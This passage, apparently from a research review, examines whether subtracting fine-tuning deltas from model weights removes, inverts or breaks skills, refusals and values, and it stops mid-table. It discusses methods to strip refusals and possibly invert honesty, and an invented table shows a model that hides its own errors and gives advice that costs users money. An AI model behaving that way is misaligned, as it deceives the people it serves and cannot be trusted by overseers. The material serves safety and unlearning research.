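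Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, compared eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion weights. The methods were meant to remove either the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles. Negation was among the most effective at removing memorised passages and facts, but it also sharply reduced the models' knowledge of material they were supposed to keep (for Harry Potter, pages from a fan encyclopedia). It worked poorly on larger collections and on several removal requests in a row.

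*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation* reaches a similar conclusion. According to its mathematical analysis, the task-vector method converges, which makes it less likely than gradient ascent to overshoot on a single unlearning request. The method's delta comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which has little left to learn once the model predicts the text well, whereas gradient ascent can keep making the model worse indefinitely. But the damage from negation still accumulates when developers subtract one delta after another.

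These benchmarks provide little evidence about inversion because they count it as a failure. The ideal in MUSE is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, so a perfect score means removal and nothing more. One of its tests penalises overshooting, because if a model assigns the forgotten text an abnormally low probability, an outsider can infer that the text was once in its training data. Seven of the eight methods had severe privacy problems on this test because they removed too little or too much. Someone building a misaligned model would want the overshoot, but unlearning researchers choose their settings to avoid it.

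### A robot that forgets one skill and loses others

In the most thorough audit of subtraction, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Their main model could carry out ten household tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. For each task, they also trained a specialist from a shared base model and subtracted the base model's weights from the specialist's to get the delta for that skill. They then subtracted one delta at a time from the main model and tested each edited model on all ten tasks, with 20 attempts per task.

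This differs from negation as defined earlier because the subtraction starts from a model that already has the skill. If skills added up in the weights, subtracting one copy of a task's delta would undo the training for that task without affecting the other nine.

At λ = 1, subtracting a skill's delta removed that skill and spared the others only roughly, and only for five of the ten skills. For those five, success on the subtracted skill fell to 15% or less, while the other nine kept, on average, 57.8% of their normal success rate. When the delta was for putting a bowl on a plate or putting a wine bottle on a rack, success on all ten tasks fell to zero. The remaining three skills were harder to remove. After the researchers subtracted the delta for turning on the stove, the robot still turned on the stove every time, but its success on the other nine tasks fell to 37% of normal.

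That last result doesn't fit any of the three outcomes by which a single edit is usually judged (removal, inversion and breakage), because the edit broke almost everything except its target. A researcher who tested only the target would miss this damage and conclude that the subtraction had done nothing.

To give each of the five suppressible skills its best chance, Wang, Guo and colleagues chose λ separately for each one. Their rule was to take the smallest λ that brought the target to zero, and to prefer the setting that did best on the other skills. Ilharco and colleagues had done the reverse, fixing a limit on the damage and accepting whatever happened to the target. The robot researchers then tested their chosen settings from 20 starting positions that they had not used to choose λ:

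| Skill subtracted | λ | Success on that skill | Normal success kept by the other nine | Success on the worst-hit other skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

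Suppression held in every attempt on the new positions, although zero successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. The other skills kept only 52% of their normal success on average, and four of the five edits completely disabled at least one skill with no obvious connection to the target.

Small changes in λ made a large difference. At λ = 1, the cream-cheese edit left 15% success on its target, while the other skills kept 64%. Raising λ to 1.25 to remove the remaining success destroyed nearly all the other skills. At λ = 1.5, every edit reduced its target to zero, including the three that had previously fallen short, but the other skills were broadly damaged too. A λ that suits one delta may also be badly wrong for another delta from the same data. When the researchers trained the drawer specialist three times with the same settings and subtracted each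 delta at λ = 1, the edited robots opened the drawer 0%, 70% and 5% of the time.

Two controls show that the direction of the edit still matters. A random change of the same size reduced success on the drawer task by only about a quarter. Adding the drawer delta instead of subtracting it left drawer success at 50%. Surprisingly, adding more of what the specialist had learned made the robot worse at the specialist's own task. The model that could do all ten tasks was already well tuned, so a large change in either direction made it worse.

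Subtraction also did worse on other sets of tasks. In two sets whose tasks share the same movements or the same intermediate steps, the untargeted skills averaged 5.8% and 11.7% success. In a third, no edit suppressed its target while leaving the other skills usable. Subtracting the deltas of two skills together, each at a reduced λ of 0.71, left the remaining skills at 10% success, and subtracting three or more left the robot unable to do anything. The basic pattern carried over to OpenVLA, a larger robot model that produces movements differently. There the edits suppressed all three skills that the model had been good at, and the other skills averaged 50.8% success.

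Methods that use data at the time of the edit could do better, but not always. For the drawer task, the researchers ran several alternatives on the same tests:

| Method | Drawer task | Average success on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 93.3% |
| Subtraction | 0% | 73.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with practice on other skills (NegGrad+) | 0% | 66.1% |
| A second method of the same kind (Gradient-Difference) | 0% | 88.3% |
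| Retraining without the drawer task | 0% | 95.6% |

Robots are very different from chatbots, and a robot's success rate at opening a drawer, like a toxicity score, cannot fall below zero, so neither can show opposite behavior. The audit did not measure whether an edited robot did the opposite, such as pushing an open drawer shut. Its findings about damage may still apply to language models that act as agents, because they also work in many steps. A slightly wrong movement changes what the robot sees next, so an error that looks harmless in one step can ruin the whole attempt. In one comparison, the edit that made the robot useless raised the model's ordinary prediction error less than an edit that left it working. Perplexity, which Ilharco and Zhang used as a control for text, also measures one-step error.

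Finally, Wang, Guo and colleagues tested whether subtraction had erased the drawer skill. They retrained the edited model on the drawer task and gave the same training to a base model that had never learned it. After 250 training steps, the edited model succeeded 85% of the time and the base model 0%. This was one skill and one training run, but it suggests that subtraction had suppressed the skill without erasing it. A model that has lost a trained behaviour this way may look like one that never had it, yet respond very differently to being retrained on it.

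## Why does weight arithmetic work nearby and fail further out?

In the robot experiments, raising λ from 1 to 1.25 while subtracting one skill destroyed nearly all the other skills. Calculus helps explain why subtraction can work over a short distance and fail a little further out.

Let f be any smooth measure of what a model does. It might be how strongly the model prefers honest answers to false ones, or its loss on a control task (loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Near the starting model, a Taylor expansion approximates f along the line of edited models:

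f(θ₀ + sτ) ≈ f(θ₀) + s g·τ + ½s² τᵀHτ

Negation with coefficient λ means s = −λ. The gradient g holds one number for each weight, the rate at which f rises when that weight alone increases. Multiplying each number in g by the matching number in τ and adding up the results gives g·τ, the slope of f along the delta. H, the Hessian, is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. The product τᵀHτ reduces the whole table to one number, the curvature of f along the delta. (The raised T means that the first τ is a row of numbers rather than a column.)

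The slope term changes sign with s, so if adding the delta makes a model more honest, subtracting it makes the model less honest. Inversion relies on this. The curvature term depends on s², so it has the same sign in both directions. Doubling the distance doubles the slope term but quadruples the curvature term, so if the control loss curves upwards, moving far enough either way will raise it.

### A worked example

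Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's honesty score is 0.5 + 1.5s. A score of 0 means the model leans neither way, and at −1 or below it lies consistently. Its control loss is 2 + 0.05s², and the researchers will accept a rise in that loss of up to 0.2.

| λ | Honesty score | Control loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | Starting model |
| 0.33 | 0.0 | 2.01 | Removal |
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.05 | Inversion |
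| 2 | −2.5 | 2.20 | Inversion, at the limit of acceptable damage |
| 3 | −4.0 | 2.45 | Inversion with too much breakage |

The usable range starts at λ = (0.5 + 1)/1.5 = 1, where the honesty score reaches −1, and ends at λ = √(0.2/0.05) = 2, where the control loss reaches its limit.

There may often be no usable range of λ. If the starting model had an honesty score of 2.5 instead of 0.5, inversion would need a λ of at least 2.3, which is past the limit. This is consistent with Ilharco and colleagues' report that negation works poorly on behaviour the starting model already shows strongly. More curvature can also eliminate the usable range. With a control loss of 2 + 0.25s², the limit falls to about 0.9, and the model fails the control task before it starts to lie consistently.

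### Why success at s = 1 guarantees nothing at s = −1

Suppose the control loss also has a slope, so that it equals 2 − 0.1s + 0.1s². At s = 1 the slope and curvature terms cancel, and the delta looks harmless because the loss is exactly 2.00, the same as before fine-tuning. When s is negative the two terms add, so the loss rises to 2.20 at s = −1 and 2.60 at s = −2. The usable range has shrunk to the single value λ = 1.

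Training makes this kind of cancellation more likely because developers discard runs that damage the model at s = 1, but they never test s = −1.

The loss that fine-tuning directly reduces shows the asymmetry most clearly. *DisTaC* (2025), a paper on merging models, uses the fact that the slope of this loss is zero once fine-tuning reaches its best point. For a small delta, that means g + Hτ ≈ 0. Multiplying by τ gives g·τ ≈ −τᵀHτ, so with k standing for τᵀHτ the loss is

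loss(s) ≈ loss(0) − ks + ½ks²

Fine-tuning therefore lowers the loss by k/2, while negation at λ = 1 raises it by 3k/2, three times the drop from fine-tuning. At λ = 2 the rise is 4k, eight times that drop. As λ grows, the model quickly becomes bad at producing the text it was fine-tuned on, but the loss doesn't measure what it produces instead.

Negation is also closer to gradient ascent than the earlier comparisons suggest. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that after one epoch (one pass through the data) of plain gradient descent, the delta is the negative of the gradient times the learning rate, which sets the step size. Subtracting that delta therefore amounts to one step of gradient ascent. Ordinary gradient ascent recalculates its direction after each step, whereas negation moves a fixed distance along one line. For longer training the match is only approximate, but in the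 image experiments that *Model Merging* (2026) describes, the first epoch accounted for most of the delta's size and direction. This may be why stopping partway towards the gradient-ascent model worked so well for Ilharco and colleagues.

### Saturation, layers and overlap

The expansion omits terms in s³ and higher powers, which matter more as the distance grows. One source of these terms is saturation, where a response flattens out. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing) start at 4 and fall by 1.5 for each unit of λ. The refusal rate starts at 98% and is still 92% at λ = 1, but it drops to 73% at λ = 2 and 38% at λ = 3. The log-odds fall steadily, while the refusal rate hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. Damage to other abilities may build up throughout.

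Interactions between layers can prevent inversion altogether. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each might output the product of the two weights. If both weights start at 1 and fine-tuning raises them to 1.5, adding s times the delta gives an output of (1 + 0.5s)². The output rises from 1 to 2.25 when we add the delta, and falls to 0.25 at s = −1 and to 0 at s = −2. Subtracting more makes it rise again, because two negative weights have a positive product, so no amount of subtraction makes the output negative.

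If fine-tuning had instead raised only one weight, from 1 to 2.25, the fine-tuned model would have produced the same output. But subtracting that delta would give outputs of −0.25 at s = −1 and −1.5 at s = −2. Two deltas that have the same effect when added can therefore have quite different effects when subtracted.

Subtracting a delta can also damage other abilities that share parts of the network with the target skill. *Unmerge* (2026), which presents an unlearning method based on task arithmetic, measures this overlap at each layer by the angles between input signals from data to forget and those from data to keep. A change that acts only along one direction has no effect on a signal at right angles to it, but a signal receives 80% of the change if the cosine of the angle is 0.8. This damage is in the slope term, so even the smallest subtraction causes some.

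Even training designed to separate a subject from a model's other knowledge leaves it closer to related subjects than to unrelated ones. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes a series of models trained to separate biology from other topics to varying degrees. As that training increased, biology separated from neighbouring topics only about two-thirds as much as from more distant ones. For a weight change that alters a model's values, the neighbours might include the skills the model needs to lie well, such as knowing the truth and understanding the user's question.

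### Would a perfectly straight line be enough?

The theory most favourable to inversion treats every output of the model as a linear function of its weights near θ₀. This is the tangent-space account, named after the flat surface that touches a curved one at a point. If it held exactly, subtraction would mirror fine-tuning:

f(θ₀ − λτ) = f(θ₀) − λ[f(θ_ft) − f(θ₀)]

Even this would not guarantee a coherent opposite. A language model gives every possible next word a score and favours the words with the highest scores. Here is an invented case with three options, where honesty training lowers the score for gibberish more than the score for a lie:

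| Model | Honest word | False word | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for honesty | 5 | 1 | −8 |
| Starting model | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Negated, λ = 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Negated, λ = 3 | −3 | 5 | 4 |
| Negated, λ = 4 | −5 | 6 | 7 |

The model starts to lie at λ = 1 and has broken down by λ = 4, even though every score changes linearly with λ. Subtraction raises the scores that fine-tuning lowered, and fine-tuning may have lowered the scores of some other outputs more than the score of a lie, so those outputs could overtake the lie as λ grows.

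*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* proves that the tangent-space account is approximately correct for some networks between the starting and fine-tuned models. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the network's width. The proof assumes a sufficiently wide network that predicts a single number, and a learning rate that shrinks as the width grows. As explained earlier, its result on negation does not extend past the starting model.

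*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested the linear account on CLIP. It applied ordinary fine-tuning deltas to linearised copies of the model, which keep the expansion's slope term but have no curvature. The copies did much worse on the fine-tuned tasks than the actual fine-tuned models, so ordinary fine-tuning must rely on curvature.

For negation, however, the linearised copies did better. In the smallest model, ordinary negation reduced average accuracy on the eight target tasks to 24.0%, while negating the same weight changes in a linearised copy reduced it to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the linearised model itself and then negating the resulting weight changes reduced it to 10.9%, with nearly the same control accuracy as ordinary negation. In the largest model, this last method reduced target accuracy to 7.9%. These results are good evidence that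 curvature limits ordinary negation. But guessing would average about 5% on these tasks, and average accuracy never fell below that, so the results show better removal but no sign of inversion.

### Weight disentanglement

If CLIP isn't linear, why does arithmetic on its weights work at all? Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that it needs only weight disentanglement, meaning that each delta changes the model's output on its own task's inputs and nowhere else. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs, the condition is

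f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = h₁(x; α₁τ₁) + h₂(x; α₂τ₂) + h₀(x)

where x is an input and α₁ and α₂ are the coefficients. The function h₁ is zero for every input outside task 1, h₂ is zero outside task 2, and h₀ is zero inside both tasks and equals the starting model's output everywhere else. None of these functions has to be linear.

To measure how far a model falls short, the researchers compared its predictions with one delta applied and with both applied. They counted how often adding the second delta changed the answer on the first delta's task, did the same for the other task, and added the two rates. This sum, the disentanglement error, was very small near θ₀ and increased once both coefficients were above 1. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reduced the error further by fine-tuning a linearised model with an added penalty.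 Most of the remaining error was at coefficients above 1, which the paper describes as never used in practice. A researcher who wants a model with strongly opposite behaviour might well need to go at least that far from θ₀ in the other direction.

Weight arithmetic depends on a property that models acquire in pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights and fine-tuned their smallest model on each of eight tasks separately, accuracy averaged 48.5%. Adding all eight weight changes together gave only 5.5%, about the level of guessing.

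Ilharco and colleagues found that deltas for different tasks were usually nearly perpendicular, and suspected that this was why the deltas interfered so little. The exceptions were related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and house numbers. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) identifies a condition that guarantees disentanglement and also makes certain weight vectors perpendicular. Encouraging perpendicular weights during fine-tuning improved several task-arithmetic methods. Perpendicular deltas can still interact through the Hessian, so they aren't necessarily independent.

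Disentanglement describes which inputs a delta affects but doesn't specify how the model behaves on them. Subtracting a perfectly disentangled delta could make the model give no answer, random answers or consistent lies on the delta's own task. The definition also fits values poorly. Harmful requests may form a fairly distinct set of inputs, but honesty matters for nearly every question, so few inputs fall outside an honesty delta's task.

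### What has been proved about negation

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the network is linear. It studies a very small transformer with one layer and one attention head (transformers are the type of network behind current language models). Each task assigns one of two labels to an input, depending on whether the task's pattern or its opposite appears more often in that input.

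The researchers start with θ₀, add the whole delta for task 1 and subtract λ times the delta for task 2. A number α between −1 and 1 measures how closely the patterns of the two tasks match. The theorem guarantees a low error on task 1 and a substantial error on task 2 in these cases:

- If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), any λ of zero or more works, although the bound on task 1's error grows in proportion to λ.
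- If the tasks conflict (α below 0), λ must be above a small threshold and below a limit of order 1/α².
- If the tasks support each other (α above 0), the theorem guarantees nothing for subtraction. It covers only leaving out the second delta or adding a little of it, and only when α is not too close to 1.

The theorem proves removal at most, since a high error on the target task (task 2) doesn't prove that the model does the opposite. A model that always outputs zero would also have a substantial error. The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f, 0), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f is the model's output, so this model's loss would be 1. For unrelated tasks, the guarantee already holds at λ = 0, when nothing has been subtracted, because the model never learned task 2.

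One of the paper's experiments does look like inversion. An image model had to classify red and green digits as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. When colour was unrelated to the answer in task 2, the best edit left task 2 accuracy at chance (50.3%). When task 2 reversed the colours, the best edit left task 2 accuracy at 4.97% and task 1 accuracy at 94.2%.

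But a model that used only the colour rule from task 1 would score 95% on task 1 and 5% on task 2. The edited model contains the whole task 1 delta, so it probably learned its "opposite" behaviour from ordinary training on task 1. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues report good unlearning of the conflicting task from λ = 0 upwards. The experiment shows that a model can score far below chance when it already has a competing rule, but it gives no evidence that subtraction can create such a rule.

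The paper's test on a language model shows that subtraction can harm a related skill almost as much as the targeted one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They then subtracted a delta from fine-tuning the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone. At λ = 1, a measure of how closely the model's output matched the original text fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

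### Learning rate, training time and the size of the delta

The result depends on the direction of the delta τ and the distance moved, which is λ times the length of τ. Changing λ can therefore compensate for a change in the length of τ alone. Doubling every number in τ means that λ = 0.5 gives the model that λ = 1 gave before. But fine-tuning for longer or with larger steps usually changes the direction too, and can add changes that have little to do with the intended behaviour.

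Ilharco and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate by adding deltas for handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Higher rates reduced the accuracy of both the combined model and the separately fine-tuned ones, but the combined model got worse faster. They did not repeat this test for negation, but a high learning rate probably hurts it too, since the damage presumably comes from moving into more strongly curved regions.

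Longer training often adds little that is useful. In the same experiments, the delta soon pointed in nearly its final direction, and adding a delta taken after a few hundred steps worked about as well as adding the final one. *Model Merging* similarly found that merging models trained for one epoch worked as well as merging fully trained ones.

The type of training also matters. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's path over time and calculated R², the share of the weight's movement that the line explains. R² was typically near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. A delta from this kind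 of reinforcement learning may therefore represent one consistent direction better than a delta from supervised fine-tuning.

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the straightness of the paths to the noisy reward, which lets only frequent, consistent patterns build up over many steps. The small size of the updates did not explain it, since even weights that changed by more than 5% had an average R² above 0.7. However, behaviour may not change in a straight line even when the weights do, and the training path includes no measurements behind the starting point.

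LoRA deltas seem at least as suitable for subtraction as full ones, as the GPT-2 experiments suggested. When Li and colleagues repeated their book experiment with LoRA, training only 0.35% as many parameters, the match with the first Harry Potter book fell by 36%, almost as much as with full fine-tuning. The match with the second fell by 24% instead of 35%. A possible reason from their theory is that each task in the simplified network depends on a single pattern, so a rank-one change captures nearly all the useful part of a delta. Values may depend on many more patterns.

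### Extrapolating forwards from aligned models

Researchers have also gone past the fine-tuned model, at the other end of the line. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models that had learned to follow instructions and then gone through preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. Their method, ExPO, adds a further fraction of the preference-training delta. They tried fractions from 0.1 to 0.5, so s ranged from 1.1 to 1.5, and chose the best one using a separate model that scores answers.

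All twelve models improved on a benchmark where a judge model compares their answers with GPT-4's. Their win rates, adjusted for answer length, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. General abilities also improved slightly overall. The researchers explain these gains with the slope term, reasoning that if preference training stopped while the model was still improving, a small further step in the same direction should help.

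This is encouraging for weight arithmetic beyond the trained endpoints, but it is an easier test than inversion. ExPO moves at most half a delta past a working model and needs only a slightly better version of the same behaviour. Reaching λ = 1 means moving a whole delta past the starting model to get a behaviour that model may rarely show. Moving backward does have one advantage if fine-tuning nearly reached its best point, because the slope is close to zero there but still steep at the starting model.

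ExPO also amplifies what a model learns unintentionally. In Zheng and colleagues' controlled tests, the preferred answers in the training data were longer on average than the rejected ones. For a model trained on 20% of the data, extrapolation raised the adjusted win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%. For one trained on 40%, the rate rose only from 14.6% to 16.6%, and even a very small extrapolation made answers much longer. Higher learning rates and more epochs also reduced the benefit of extrapolation. The researchers suspect that the model trained on 40% had learned to prefer length for its own sake. Subtracting a delta that includes this preference would probably make answers shorter as well as worse, and a judge might mistake some of that difference for a change in values.

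*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reduce this kind of noise by fitting one direction to all the saved checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run, whereas ExPO uses only the first and last. This might also give a less noisy delta to subtract.

ExPO worked only when one of the two models had been trained from the other to match human preferences. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-following version made performance worse, perhaps because instruction training does not mainly target human preferences. Two separately trained versions of the same base model brought no benefit, and models from different bases could make the result collapse. Computing a values delta therefore probably requires the exact checkpoint from just before the values training. Zheng and colleagues found that the developers of many well-known open models, including Llama 3, Gemma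 and Qwen, had published the final model without that checkpoint.

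## What happens when the subtracted delta taught safety or values?

The easiest delta to compute is often the whole difference between a pretrained model and its finished chat version. It contains writing style, refusals and values as well as the ability to act as an assistant, so subtracting it would damage all of them.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria ran into this problem in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) while looking for a delta that contained only safety. They point out that the usual alignment methods train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between an aligned model and its parent contains both.

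A cleaner design applies to values the method Zhang and colleagues used for toxicity, starting from a model that already follows instructions (θ₀). Researchers train this model further on the values alone, define τ as only the weight change from that training, and subtract τ from θ₀.

Other learned traits can remain in τ, such as the preference for long answers that ExPO amplified. If the examples of honest advice are also gentle and full of bullet points, τ will contain that tone and format as well as honesty.

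Deltas for opposite traits can have a lot in common. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on high and low versions of five personality traits, producing ten deltas. Cosine similarities across the ten were above 0.3, although the deltas for high and low extraversion, for example, should point in roughly opposite directions if each held only its trait. The researchers attributed the similarity to the conversational style that all ten training sets shared.

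Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found something similar with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. They trained models from the same instruction-tuned model to prefer either harmless or harmful answers, using three seeds for each. The harmless deltas had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with one another, and the harmful deltas 0.88. But the difference between the harmless and harmful models had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 across seeds. The most likely explanation is that most of what the seeds shared was also common to both goals, so subtracting one model from the other removed it and left mainly noise. A delta can therefore be very similar across seeds and still contain little of the value it is named after.

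The problem largely went away with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The difference then had a cosine of 0.999 across seeds, and the harmless and harmful deltas pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine of −0.68, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Less than half of one delta's squared length therefore lies along the other, so subtracting the good delta is very different from adding the bad one.

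### Losing refusals is different from having bad values

A model that has lost its refusals can look misaligned on a safety test without having bad values. Here is how four imaginary models might behave:

| Model | Asked to write a scam letter | Asked to plan a household budget | Finds a mistake in its own earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Declines | Gives sound advice | Reports it |
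| No longer refuses | Writes it | Gives sound advice | Reports it |
| Indifferent to the values | Writes it | Gives sound advice, since that is the usual answer | Reports it only if the task calls for it |
| Pursues the opposite values | May write it or decline | Gives advice that will cost the user money | Hides it |

When a model only stops refusing, the harmful aim still comes from the user. A benchmark of harmful requests tests only the scam letter, so it can't distinguish the last three models, and the worst one might even score as safe if it declined to help.

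*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives some evidence that training can weaken a model's safety behavior without coming close to reversing its values. The paper used reinforcement learning to reward models for not refusing, including some that had already been trained to have a particular character. Every model then took harmful actions more often in a test of AI agents. Lying increased in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but barely in the character-trained models, and egregious emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

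Refusals are also easy to damage by accident. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studied vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raised the success rate of harmful requests by 10.6 points. Removing a component averaged from the vectors for three other behaviours cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the effect on sycophancy, so much of the damage to refusals had little to do with sycophancy. A negated model might refuse less for a similar reason, regardless of what the subtracted fine-tuning taught.

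A negation study should therefore score refusals separately from values. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers one possible measure of values, with 44 prompts and a grading scale on which a score of 4 or 5 counts as misaligned. It also found that some problems, such as made-up facts, increase after any fine-tuning, so it subtracts the scores of a model fine-tuned on harmless code.

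### Evidence from repairing safety training

Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a method called RESTA to repair models that had lost some of their safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, computer code and mathematics. None of this was meant to be harmful, but the models gave more unsafe answers afterwards. To build a "safety vector", the researchers fine-tuned the original safe model on harmful answers and subtracted the result from the safe model. They then added half of this vector to each of the five models. These are the average shares of unsafe answers to 550 harmful questions:

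| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe model | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After fine-tuning on other tasks | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| With half the safety vector added | 13.2% | 4.7% |

Some of the data used to make the vector came from these same questions, but the repair also reduced the share of unsafe answers on a separate benchmark, from 18.2% to 5.9% with LoRA and from 10.6% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. Scores on the models' own tasks fell by only 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively.

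One vector repaired five different models with little loss of skill in languages, code and mathematics, so whatever governs refusals must be fairly separable from those skills. The safety tests measured only answers to harmful questions, though, so they provide no evidence that values have a separable direction. Subtracting the whole vector from the safe model would only give back the model trained on harmful answers, as with the safety vector in *LSSF*. *LSSF* builds its vector from the difference between two such models because breaking safety training takes much less data than instilling it.

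Even the separation between safety and skills is imperfect. *EnchTable* (2025) treats a safety vector that is too long as likely to interfere with a model's other training. It scales the vector to a length comparable to that of the task's delta, then adjusts how much of the vector to merge based on how strongly the two interfere.

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested true negation of harm deltas. They fine-tuned two aligned chat models on harmful answers, then subtracted each delta from the chat model it started from. On five sets of harmful questions, plain subtraction slightly raised the share of unsafe answers in nine of ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. It should have made the models safer if harmful and safe behavior were opposite ends of a single line.

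Keeping only the largest entries of the delta worked much better. It lowered the unsafe share in all ten comparisons, for example from 19.8% to 12.9% for Llama 2 and from 61.0% to 39.8% for Mistral on the same questions. The benefit depended on keeping few entries. In one test the unsafe share was 8.5% with no edit, 6% with 10% of the entries and 9% with 40%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell as the researchers kept more entries. The useful part of the harm delta seems to be in a small share of its entries, and subtracting the rest does damage.

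Plain subtraction reduced unsafe answers in all fifteen comparisons on three models fine-tuned for mathematics or code, but it failed on the chat models, and it is unclear why. A lack of harmful behaviour to remove can't be the whole reason, since Mistral gave unsafe answers to 61% of one question set before the subtraction.

Earlier research had shown that changing a small part of a model can remove most of its refusals. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) aims to make models less fragile in this way. Its method, ABS-Align, temporarily switches off the neurons that matter most for refusing, a few at a time, and uses preference training to teach the rest of the network to refuse without them. It switches those neurons back on at the end. Despite the paper's title, the method has little to do with subtracting deltas.

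The tests of ABS-Align used four models with roughly two to eight billion weights each and scored harmful answers from 0 (no use to the user) to 1. Attacking the refusal mechanism produced scores between 0.57 and 0.80 in the original models, and between 0.05 and 0.30 after ABS-Align. The success rate of attacks that only reword the request also fell, from 42–69% to 13–33%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests stayed at 4% or below.

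So refusals can depend on a small part of a model, but they don't always, and how separable they are depends on the training. The treated models also became more truthful, which may be a sign that safety overlaps with other good behaviour, though the extra training data could also explain this. If ABS-Align spreads refusals through more of the network, subtracting its delta might well break more than subtracting an ordinary safety delta would.

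### Going past the starting model

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum*, came closest to testing the question directly. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then subtracted the delta from the same Mistral model. They scored each edited model by how often it assigned a higher probability to the safe answer in a prewritten pair. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and a fully inverted one would score 0%.

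The starting model favoured the safe answer 53% of the time, and adding the whole delta raised this to 93%. Subtracting the delta gave inconsistent scores, and the model never became fully "unsafe", even at large values of λ.

This counts against inversion because the conditions were favourable. Negation works poorly when the starting model already shows a behaviour strongly, but here the starting model had almost no preference. As a rough estimate, the whole delta raised the log-odds of favouring the safe answer from 0.12 to 2.59, so an equal step the other way would give −2.35, or about a 9% chance of favouring the safe answer. The mixed scores fit removal or breakage better, though preference scores alone can't distinguish between the two. They also don't show what the model would write, since a model can assign a fairly high probability to a harmful answer and still refuse when asked.

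The same researchers had more success with expertise. They trained the model to prefer expert answers to general ones, and general answers to ones that avoid the question. Negating the medical version changed which answer the model considered most probable:

| Model | Expert | General | Avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Negated, λ = 0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
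| Negated, λ = 1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

The ranking reversed, and the model's own replies changed too. GPT-4 sorted the replies into the same three groups and put 75% of them in the avoidance group at λ = 1.2. At λ = 1.4, the figure was 85% with the financial delta and 95% with the legal delta. This is the best evidence here that subtracting a delta can turn a language model towards the opposite of what it learned.

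This evidence is limited. GPT-4 had to choose one of three labels, so a garbled reply could have counted as avoidance. Every percentage from this test is a multiple of 5, which suggests a sample of only about 20 replies. Avoidance is also an easy opposite for subtraction to produce, because an instruction-tuned model can already decline questions. An unsafe answer has to be different for every question, which may be one reason subtracting the safety delta did not produce the opposite behavior. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that their safety data lacked the graded levels of the expertise data.

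The medical delta contained something much broader than medical expertise. Subtracting it at λ = 1.2 also made the model favour avoidance on 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones, but the share of safe answers it favoured fell only from 58% to 57%.

### Subtracting a personality

Sun and colleagues tested character more directly, by subtracting each of their ten personality deltas at λ = 1. They interviewed the edited models using a standard questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

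| Trait | Starting model | After training low | High delta subtracted | Low delta subtracted |
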